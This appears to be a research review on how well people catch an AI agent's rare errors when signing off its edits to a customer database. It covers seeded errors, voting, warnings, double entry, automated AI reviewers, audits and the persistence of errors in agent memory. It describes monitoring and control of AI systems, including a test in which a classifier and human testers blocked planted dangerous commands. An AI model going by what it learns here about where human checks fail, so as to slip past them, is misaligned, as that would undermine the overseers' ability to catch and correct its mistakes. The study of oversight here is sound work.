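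Two of the studies varied how often the suggestions were right. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures correct for half the participants and wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, and the two groups performed about equally well. Three figures may be too few for people to form a lasting opinion of an AI, and errors were common for both groups afterwards. The study also does not appear to have given people feedback, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an assistant's past accuracy made no clear difference when people received no feedback.

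In the first part of their study, Levy and colleagues varied how often software offered the right label. Clinicians marked a phrase and then saw a list of ten possible labels. They could choose one or search for a label themselves. The list contained a right label 83% of the time for one group and 73% of the time for another, because the researchers had removed right labels from some of the second group's lists.

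The clinicians were good at judging when to distrust the list. For phrases where the software itself had failed to find a right label, both groups searched further more than 80% of the time. But for phrases where the researchers had removed a label that the software would normally have found, clinicians searched only 73% of the time. They marked and labelled 53% of these phrases correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups.

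People apparently judged each list partly by whether the software usually got that kind of phrase right. That strategy works as long as the software fails where people expect it to. If a better AI makes most of its remaining mistakes on entries that look routine, such as an ordinary change of address, employees will have less reason to check them. This is an inference from only 13 clinicians, who were choosing labels for medical phrases.

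In the second part of the study, flagging the software's low-confidence labels had no noticeable effect on how often five clinicians corrected wrong labels. The flagged labels were wrong 30% of the time, compared with 10% for high-confidence labels. Some of the clinicians said they paid little attention to the flags.

The court records also show how much people can miss when errors are fairly rare and no AI is involved. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six that the court should have refused because of serious defects, but the court had granted all 92. Students without the assistant rejected 73% of the cases with such defects.

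Serious defects were about equally rare in both settings (6 of 92 cases for the court and 11 of 204 for the students), so rarity alone cannot explain this difference. The students had up to ten minutes per case instead of about four, and a checklist covering every requirement. They also knew they were in a study. Each student had reviewed only a dozen cases, whereas court staff may have handled hundreds, most of them without a serious defect. That experience could have made the staff less likely to expect one.

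## Which changes to the review process help people catch rare errors?

Reviewers tend to catch more errors when they see errors more often, when checking takes less effort, or when they have to work out the answer themselves. Warnings have had mixed results, and taking a majority vote among several reviewers can cause more errors to be missed. Few if any experiments tested these remedies with errors as rare as the 2 in 100 in the customer database, so their value there is mostly inferred.

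### Seeding errors and balancing feedback

If the employee misses wrong addresses because they are rare, the company can show her more of them by placing known errors, called *seeded errors*, among the real proposals. The software discards these errors after her review, even if she approves them. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Seeding enough errors to change how often the reviewer expects them would add to her work. To raise the error share from 2% to 10%, the company would have to add about 89 seeded errors to every 1,000 real proposals. Reaching 50% would take 960, which would nearly double the number of proposals she reviews.

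Measuring her catch rate with seeded errors takes much less work. Fifty seeded errors give as much information as the 50 natural errors in 2,500 proposals, and nobody has to find out which proposals are wrong. If she catches 30, her true catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. This range applies to real errors only if the seeded ones are equally hard to notice, so a company that seeds obvious typing mistakes will overestimate how many wrong addresses she catches.

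A company can also choose which cases people get feedback on. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells, called blasts. They learned the right answer after labeling a third of the images and got no feedback on the rest. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed blasts. Of the images with feedback, 20% showed blasts for about half the participants and 50% did for the others.

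When 20% of the test images showed blasts, matching the real rate, participants missed 35–40% of the blasts among the other images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy cells. With balanced test images, they missed fewer blasts but raised more false alarms, so their mistakes were split much more evenly between the two.

This looks like a shift in the criterion (c). If participants' discrimination (d′) stayed the same and the two error rates became equal, both would be about 23%. With the same shift, reviewers checking 1,000 edits, 20 of them wrong, would catch about three more errors and reject about 100 more correct edits. Balanced feedback would then be worthwhile only if missing an error does more than 30 times as much harm as rejecting a correct edit. That may well be true when the error sends a parcel to the wrong address and the rejected edit would have updated a phone number.

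The balanced test images also raised the share of blasts among all images from 20% to 30%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one for measuring performance and one for training. Errors are as rare in the first set as in real work, and more common in the second. If the company measured the employee's catch rate on the training set, she would probably look better than she is on an ordinary day.

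### Asking for a probability

A yes-or-no answer hides any suspicion that reviewers may have but consider too weak to justify an objection. In the same experiment, about half the participants answered yes or no, and the others used a slider to rate how likely the image was to show a blast. The researchers combined the answers of nine people for each image. The table shows the results for participants who had blasts in 20% of their test images.

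| Source of the answer | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated probability | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, majority of yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, average probability recalibrated for each person and for the group | about 9% | about 3% |

*Recalibration* corrects stated probabilities that are systematically too low or too high. Epping and colleagues used the formula

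ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They estimated α and β from the test images, whose right answers they knew. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for example, the formula triples the odds. A stated 30% becomes 56%, which counts as a blast, while a stated 10% becomes 25%, which does not.

The group's averages needed such a correction. Among images the group had rated between 29% and 43% likely to show a blast, about three quarters did show one. Raising these probabilities allowed many missed blasts to be caught and added few false alarms. Correcting each person's ratings separately led to more misses, perhaps because each person had seen too few test images for a reliable estimate.

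The employee could likewise rate her doubt about each edit from 0 to 100, and the company could decide how much doubt should stop a change. The company would need known errors to choose that threshold well. The method also depends on her suspecting something. If she never opened the customer's email, she would report little doubt even if the address was wrong. The 9% miss rate also required nine people per image, and few companies would pay that many people to check a postcode.

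### More reviewers

A company might expect three reviewers to catch more errors than one. Whether they do depends on how many of them have to object.

Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified the same kind of cells. When 10% of the images showed blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more. When 25%, 50% or 75% of the images showed blasts, majority votes resulted in fewer missed blasts and fewer false alarms than the average individual's answers.

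The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each of three reviewers independently catches a wrong edit with probability p. The majority catches it if all three object, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority's catch rate is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each have an independent probability p of noticing an error, the probability that a majority notices it is 3p² − 2p³. This is lower than p by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is between zero and one half. So when each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than notice it, a majority vote will usually miss it too, and adding more reviewers makes this more likely.

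The predicted loss is small for the students. With their catch rate of 48.9%, a majority of three would catch 48.4% of errors and a majority of seven 47.6%. The loss grows when individuals catch a smaller share of errors. The next table assumes that each reviewer catches 40% of errors and rejects 2% of correct edits, and that 20 of 1,000 edits are wrong.

| Who has to object to stop an edit | Catch rate | Escaped errors | False rejections |
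|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 40% | 12 | 20 |
| At least two of three | 35% | 13 | 1 |
| Any one of three | 78% | 4 | 58 |

If any single objection stops an edit, the catch rate almost doubles, but 58 correct edits are also rejected, and fewer than one rejection in four is justified. A lone reviewer who objected on weaker suspicion, and so rejected the same number of correct edits, would catch about 59% of the errors. Much of the gain therefore comes from having more people look.

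The majority rule tells correct suggestions from incorrect ones better than the any-objection rule or a single person does. Treating each group as one reviewer gives a d′ of 2.7 for the majority rule and 2.4 for the any-objection rule, compared with 1.8 for a single person. The majority rule misses so many errors because requiring two objections makes an already strict criterion for objecting stricter.

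All of this assumes that reviewers miss different errors. Epping and colleagues point out that rarity affects everyone in the same way, so reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In an extreme case, half of the wrong edits might look perfect on screen and get past everyone, while each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall, but three reviewers under the any-objection rule catch just under 50%, not 78%. Showing one reviewer the source email might then catch more errors than adding two more reviewers.

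### Warnings

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong is meant to reduce automation complacency and automation bias, and takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants judged whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells, while a label above each sample showed the AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong about 10 of 60 samples, all with the same 60/40 split between colours. The table shows how often participants made the same mistake as the AI on these samples.

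| Experiment | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 2: told that AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| 3: the same general warning | 32% | 35% |

The third result is not statistically significant. Only that experiment included a group that worked without AI, and this group misjudged just 4% of the same samples. Most people could therefore see the right answer, but even those who had read the warning followed the AI and made mistakes that they would rarely have made alone.

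In the first experiment, another group read the same fact in different words: 80% of the recommendations were correct. They made the mistake 20% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. The group given no information later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, so they had apparently noticed how often it failed and still followed it.

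In the first experiment, people who had read about the errors did as well as the others when the AI was right, so the warnings had no obvious downside. But a truthful warning may become less useful as the AI improves, because an employee who reads that 2% of the edits are wrong could reasonably find that reassuring.

Telling the reviewer what kind of error to look for may work better, for example to watch for customers with the same surname. This kind of reminder helped some developers in Spadini and colleagues' experiment. The company would first need to know which errors the agent tends to make.

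Paying people to be careful has also had mixed results, as the maze and emissions experiments showed.

### Arguments and guided research

Reviewers miss some errors because they do not know enough to recognise them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could help people check its own answers. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and were told that it was usually but not always correct. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

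The guidance did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without research. Each participant spent about 16 hours in total on research.

Participants also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after their research, and many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. They were often researching the wrong questions, since experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer when the model was wrong. An employee may make the same mistake if she becomes more confident that the customer lives on a street after checking only that the street exists in the right town.

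In a smaller experiment by the same team, 192 participants discussed questions with a chatbot. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked with it were right 69% of the time. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers reached 73%. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that the arguments improved accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong. Because only a quarter of its answers were wrong, this wasn't enough for a clear overall benefit, and with 2% wrong there would be even less to gain. The experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues pointed to a similar trade-off for legal provisions.

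Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people were more often right when they exchanged fewer messages with the model. They may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. In the customer database, the employee would similarly correct the edits about customers she knows and approve the rest. That helps as long as she knows things the AI doesn't, but it doesn't help her find errors in unfamiliar records.

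### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also reduce the effort of checking by showing reviewers where to look. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. The participants, 140 research professionals according to Fortune (2024), wrote two short company profiles from text that ChatGPT had produced. One group saw plain text. Another saw likely errors highlighted and likely omissions listed below the text. A third group also saw highlights on passages that were probably correct.

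| | No highlights | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time | – | No significant difference | 43% and 61% in the two tasks |

People without highlights missed 31% more errors in the first task and 10% more in the second. Highlighting had a much larger effect on omissions, probably because a missing fact leaves nothing on the page to notice. Marking the correct passages as well took people much longer and did not help them find more omissions.

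The highlights were better than many companies could produce, because people had helped create them for a hypothetical tool. A real tool would miss some errors, and reviewers might then pay less attention to passages without highlights, as developers seemed to do when GPT-4 had already commented on some lines of code. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted but did not report separate results for these in the article. Highlighting does not always work. In the study by Levy and colleagues, flags on uncertain medical labels had no noticeable effect.

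### Source links and deciding first

Linking each edit to the sentence in the customer's email that supports it would make edits faster to check. In the search model described earlier, halving the time needed to find an error also halves the number of errors missed. Links can also reveal errors that aren't visible on the approval screen. The best evidence comes from the law students who reviewed debt cases, but it is indirect because the quotations were only one part of the help they received.

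A link leads only to the evidence that the AI used. If the customer wrote again a day later to correct the address, the link would open the first email, which matches the wrong edit. The employee might find the second email if the screen listed all recent messages from that customer, though reading them would take longer.

Another option is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's suggestion, so that it can't influence their first judgement. They may still abandon a correct judgement afterwards. The teaching experts studied by Dong and colleagues, the students studied by Jones and colleagues and the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues all answered first, and still often accepted the AI's mistakes.

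However, everyone in these studies decided first, so they don't show whether people would have done even worse without doing so. Deciding first may work better when reviewers have firm evidence for their own answer. An employee who has just read "Flat 2" in an email has less reason to accept an AI's "Flat 12" than a freelancer with a vague idea about surgery has to accept an AI's answer about it.

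### Double entry

*Double entry* applies the same idea to records. Two people type the same data independently, or one person types it twice, and software reports every difference. Nobody has to find errors by reading, so the method avoids both the prevalence effect and the influence of a suggested answer.

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets by double entry, by single entry, or by single entry followed by a visual check. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Because of these errors, two thirds of the students who checked visually got a wrong value for a standard statistic calculated from the data.

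A later study is closer to sign-off, because the errors were already in the data when participants began. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly more accurate than visual checking. Reading the data aloud without a partner was faster than double entry but less accurate. Earlier studies disagreed about speed, and according to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), some had found double entry faster than other methods.

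For the customer database, the employee would read the email and type the address without seeing the AI's version. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 edits and she mistypes 10, the software finds about 30 differences between the two versions. About two thirds of these are the AI's errors, so errors are no longer rare for the person resolving the differences. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving this job to a new person, because people who correct mismatches may focus on making the two entries agree instead of checking the original.

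Double entry fails when both entries contain the same mistake. This is unlikely for a swapped digit, but an ambiguous email could mislead the AI and the employee in the same way. The larger drawback is that she has to do all the work the AI was supposed to save her. A company might therefore use double entry only for delivery addresses and let her review phone numbers in the usual way.

### Filtering and automated second reviewers

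An automated filter can send the employee only the doubtful edits and approve the rest. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are wrong, and the filter flags 16 of them along with 49 correct ones. Errors are no longer rare for her, because about a quarter of the 65 edits she reviews are wrong. In the same total time, she can also spend about 15 times as long on each edit. But the other four wrong edits go into the database without anyone reviewing them.

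The share of errors that the whole process catches is

filter's catch rate × reviewer's catch rate on flagged edits

Suppose a filter flags 80% of errors and a reviewer checks only the flagged changes, catching 75% of the errors among them. She then catches 60% of all errors. If she would have caught 40% without the filter, it helps her. If she would have caught 85%, it makes her results worse, because she can now catch at most 80%. Filtering therefore helps most when reviewers miss most errors on their own, as they seem to have done in Anthropic's test with planted commands, where the classifier blocked 89% of the commands and people blocked 14%.

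Other filters are much weaker. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* tested Claude models on 90 changes that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. At its best setting, which cost 12 cents per review, the strongest model accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. At a lower effort setting, which cost 4 cents per review, it accepted 67% of the wrong changes.

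The study estimates that about 17% of such changes are wrong before this review. At that rate, the model at its best setting would handle 1,000 changes as follows.

| | Changes | Wrong changes | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 139 | 91 | 66% |
| Accepted by the model | 861 | 76 | 9% |

A developer who reviews only the flagged changes sees mostly wrong ones, but he misses 76 errors, however carefully he works, because the model accepted them. If he instead reviews the accepted changes, he could catch some of those 76, but errors are rarer there than in the full set of changes and probably harder to notice. The model's approval may also make him less suspicious.

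The 45% may overstate the model's weakness. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them could have been reasonable. The model also seems to have memorized many of the official solutions during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes in reviews that drew on these memorized solutions and 46% in other reviews, though the changes in the first group may have been harder to judge.

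Someone has to check the edits a filter approved to learn what it misses. Checking a random sample can provide an estimate, but the person checking again sees mostly correct edits. If the Django reviewer performed equally well on database edits, 2% of which were wrong, about 1% of the edits it accepted would still be wrong. The employee would find, on average, at most one error in every 100 edits she checked.

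## What does human approval of an edit to stored information achieve?

If 98% of an AI's edits are right, human approval can raise the accuracy of what a company stores by at most two percentage points, and an inattentive reviewer may raise it by less than one. Each error a reviewer stops can still matter, because a stored error stays in the database, where colleagues and the AI rely on it. Approval also has other purposes, such as making someone responsible for a change.

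### A week of approvals

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 edits to the customer database every week, and 20 of them are wrong. Nobody appears to have measured how many such errors an employee would catch, so the table uses a low and a high catch rate from other tasks. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and people checking emissions figures caught 82% of simple digit errors. Neither rate is a forecast for the employee, because the testers had little to lose and more than half of the emissions figures were wrong.

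| | No review | 13.6% caught | 82% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped per week | 0 | 2.7 | 16.4 |
| Errors stored per week | 20 | 17.3 | 3.6 |
| Share of stored edits that are right | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Errors stored per year, if nobody finds any later | 1,040 | about 900 | about 190 |

The table assumes that she approves every correct edit. If she instead refuses 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse permission prompts, the company loses 29 good edits a week. It then loses about 11 good edits for every error she stops at the lower catch rate, and about 2 at the higher one.

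A colleague who later reads an approved edit may want to know how far to trust it. The approval changes the odds of an error as follows:

odds after approval = odds before review × miss rate / (1 − false-rejection rate)

If the reviewer rejects 3% of correct edits, her approval lowers the chance that an edit is wrong from 1 in 50 to 1 in 56 at the lower catch rate, and to 1 in 265 at the higher one. If she rejected wrong and correct edits at the same rate, her approval would not change that chance.

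Whether the review is worth her time depends on how long it takes. At half a minute per edit, she spends 8.3 hours a week. At the lower catch rate, that is about three hours for each error she stops, so the review saves time overall only if a stored error takes longer than that to fix. At the higher rate, this threshold, a version of what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, is about half an hour. It is also about half an hour for a reviewer who catches only 13.6% but spends just five seconds per edit, so a quick, superficial review may still be worthwhile.

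### How stored errors persist and spread

Once errors enter and leave the database at a steady rate, the number of wrong entries in it at any time is

errors stored per week × average number of weeks before someone corrects them

If errors last ten weeks on average, the lower catch rate leaves about 173 wrong entries in the database. The higher catch rate would leave just as many if errors lasted 48 weeks. Faster correction can therefore make up for weak sign-off in the number of wrong entries, but it can't undo the effects of an error that has already been acted on, such as a parcel delivered to the wrong house.

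Other systems may copy a wrong address before anyone corrects it. The agent also reads the database when it drafts new edits. If one customer's record wrongly contains the address of another customer with the same surname, the agent may mistake the two records for duplicates and propose to merge them. An employee who checked this proposal against the database would find that the addresses match.

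*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of spread in the notes that AI agents save for themselves. It tested three agents that looked up similar past tasks before attempting a new one. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. The table shows how often each succeeded, depending on which of its own attempts it saved.

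| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an AI judge accepted | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, because they imitated their own earlier mistakes. To confirm this, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent look up the same past tasks but replaced its saved answers with correct ones. The agent then did better, and this advantage grew over time when it had been saving everything.

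The researchers used the known answers to simulate human approval in the last row of the table, so that row shows what a perfect reviewer could achieve. Errors were also common, since the hospital agent failed at most of its tasks. If only 2% of entries were wrong, a reviewer would have much less to improve.

A single error can also remain in stored information after it stops appearing in replies. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false statement in an AI assistant's reply to a simulated user and followed it for 12 more turns. The error reappeared in about 60% of replies in the next turn, but in only about 5% by the twelfth. It lasted longer in the assistant's saved notes, and direct questions could still elicit it after it had stopped appearing in ordinary replies. The experiment used two small models and covered only cases in which the error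 had entered the notes. Still, it suggests that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that stored information is correct.

Errors also build up when an AI repeatedly edits the same text. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models change a document and then reverse the change, ten times over, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original. The three strongest models lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The best of them preserved 96.8% after two edits but only 80.9% after 20. No person reviewed the edits, though a reviewer might well have accepted the result after two. Newer models have since replaced all three.

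The same risk applies to an agent that keeps condensing its own notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports one test in which accuracy was 43% when the agent rewrote its notes in place, 50% when it only added new ones, and 77% when it kept the raw records. Changing one field of a customer record leaves the other fields unchanged, but an agent that rewrites a whole wiki page to update one sentence can damage the rest, so the reviewer has to check every line that changed.

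### Undoing an error

Version history keeps the old value when an edit replaces it, so someone can restore it. Wikipedia's volunteers rely on version history to revert harmful edits.

AI agents' notes often lack such a history. *ChronoMem* (2026), which proposes version control for such notes, explains that agents typically either add to their notes or overwrite them, which makes a faulty update hard to undo. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), a system replaced a user's home city, Berlin, with Singapore, and could not recover Berlin when a question called for it.

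Restoring the old value does not undo the effects of the wrong one. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested repairs on 150 simulated failures in shopping, travel and customer support. In some, the agent had used a fact saved about a different user. Deleting the notes the agent had looked up produced a correct answer in only 34% of cases and also removed about a fifth of the harmless notes.

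The researchers' own method traced which later steps depended on the faulty note and redid the ones that affected the answer. This corrected 85% of the answers, but 27% of those failures returned when the agent used the repaired notes again. Redoing nearly every step cut this to 7% but took about four times as many calls to the model. All of these methods started from faults that somebody had already identified, and the tracing also required a record of what each step had relied on. None of them can undo actions already taken outside the system, such as sending a parcel.

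A deleted error can come back. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent may follow a wrong rule, save a record of what it did, and later infer the same rule from that record. Their evidence for this cycle is correlational. In a more direct comparison, agents that discarded such rules after each task succeeded more often than agents that kept them, by 3 to 28 percentage points in four settings, but this does not show that the cycle caused the difference. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent corrected a note about which room it was in and later got it wrong again.

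Leaving a dated correction next to the old value may work better than silently deleting the old value. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), every model tested tended to follow an outdated conclusion when there was no newer note to compare it with. Stronger models did well when given both.

A record of who or what made each change also helps a company find related errors. Suppose the employee discovers that the agent has confused two customers with the same surname. If the database shows which version of the agent proposed each edit and which email it used, the company can search for other edits with the same fault, which would stay in place if the employee only rejected this one.

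### Approve first or correct later?

How much harm a stored error does depends largely on how soon someone discovers it:

harm of a stored error = harm per week × weeks before discovery + cost of putting it right

Sign-off is most useful when the harm comes quickly or nobody can reverse it. Later correction is enough when people notice errors soon and can easily undo them. The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of edit. Its recommendations are judgements, not experimental findings.

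| Edit | What happens if it is wrong | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| New phone number | A colleague notices at the next call and restores the old number | Version history |
| New delivery address | A parcel may leave within hours | Sign-off, or a message asking the customer to confirm |
| Merger of two customers | New orders go into the shared record, so separating the two gets harder every week | Sign-off, with both original records kept |
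| Category used only in a yearly report | Nobody may notice for months, but the correction is simple | Random audits before the report |
| Removal of a drug allergy from a medical record | A patient may suffer serious harm | Sign-off by someone who has read the source |
| Rule that an agent saves for its own future tasks | The agent repeats the error and may draw new rules from it | Sign-off, with a link to the evidence and an expiry date |

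In this table, sign-off means a review that catches a good share of the errors. At a catch rate of 13.6%, six out of seven wrong addresses would still reach the database. The company would probably do better to ask the customer, who knows the right address.

Later correction also depends on good judgement. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting saved attempts that had repeatedly led to poor results. Deletion raised the hospital agent's success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% when they judged the results against known answers, but it lowered the network agent's rate from 60.7% to 53.1% when an AI judged the results.

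### How many audits are enough?

In a random audit, someone checks a random sample of stored edits against their sources. This measures how accurate the stored edits are, whereas seeded errors measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes.

If a fraction q of the stored edits is wrong, the chance that k randomly chosen edits are all correct is (1 − q)^k. This falls to 5% when k is about 3/q. A company that audits about 300 randomly chosen edits and finds no errors can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the error share is below 1%. Claiming that the share is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 audits without an error. Lijo credits the rule to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

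The rule assumes the audits find no errors. If they find one, the company needs about 470 audits to make the 1% claim, and if they find two, about 630. The company should also fix the number of audits in advance, because an auditor who can stop whenever the results look good will make the claim too often.

Three hundred audits would usually distinguish the two catch rates in the example, since they would find about five errors on average at the lower rate and about one at the higher. But even at the higher rate, where only 0.4% of the stored edits are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits is only about one in three, so a process has to be much better than the claimed level to pass reliably.

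Auditors miss errors too. An auditor who catches 82% of errors needs about 370 clean audits to support the 1% claim, and one who catches 13.6% needs about 2,200. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by working out the entry from the source before looking at the stored one, as in double entry.

Audits remove few errors from the database. If an auditor checks 50 of the week's edits, she will on average find fewer than one of the 17 errors stored at the lower catch rate. But audits can show when sign-off is no longer needed. If the error share for phone numbers is below q†, the level below which checking isn't worthwhile, the company can let the agent save them directly. It would have to keep auditing, since a new version of the agent may make more mistakes.

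### Approval for reasons other than accuracy

Human approval would sometimes be useful even if the AI never made a factual mistake. Suppose a customer mentions in an email that she is in hospital, and the agent proposes adding this to her record. The information is true, but the employee reviewing the edit may decide that the company shouldn't keep it. If "correct" means only "factually accurate", that decision counts as a false rejection, so some of the 29 good edits lost each week may have been rejected for good reason.

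Reviewing edits may also keep the employee familiar with the records, which would help her when a customer calls or the agent breaks down. This is plausible only if she reads the edits she approves.

Other changes need approval from a person with legal authority, and that authority doesn't depend on how many errors the person catches. For example, the default judgments that the Los Angeles court should have refused were still its decisions.

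Companies may also want a person to be responsible for each change. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs power, knowledge and self-control, and that these also make a person morally responsible. On this view, a company can't make the employee responsible for a wrong address just by recording her name next to it. If she can't see the customer's email, she lacks the necessary knowledge. If the agent saves the edit whatever she clicks, her "reject" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. They present this as one possible account, based on reducing risk, and legal liability may follow different rules.

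### What the law requires, and whether it helps

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to remain aware of automation bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028. An agent that tidies customer addresses would probably not count as high-risk, but one that edits the records a bank uses to decide on loans might.

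Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, judging by the mixed results of warnings in the experiments by Vicente and Matute.

In Sterz and colleagues' summary, Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* makes the broader objection that people may be unable to supervise AI systems effectively, and that requiring them to do so may only make a flawed system look legitimate. Other critics, Sterz and colleagues add, find it ironic that institutions often adopt AI because people make mistakes and then ask the same people to catch the AI's mistakes.

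In the customer database example, the company could truthfully say that a person had approved every edit, although at the lower catch rate her approval raises accuracy only from 98.0% to 98.3%. The label "approved" could even cause more errors to remain. Suppose colleagues would notice and correct 30% of the wrong entries if nobody had approved them, but only 15% if somebody had. Then 14 of the week's 20 errors would remain without sign-off, compared with 14.7 with sign-off at the lower catch rate.

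Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed. They point to studies in which people caught a machine's errors, and to designs that combine the strengths of people and machines. In one, the machine gives a short list of answers that has a known minimum probability of containing the right one, and a person chooses if there is more than one. For some tasks, people who chose from such a list were more accurate. The employee might see "Flat 2" and "Flat 12" and open the email to decide between them.

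Green's proposed remedy is compatible with these results. According to Sterz and colleagues, he wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. For the customer database, that would mean measuring what share of realistic errors the employee catches before counting her approval as a safeguard.
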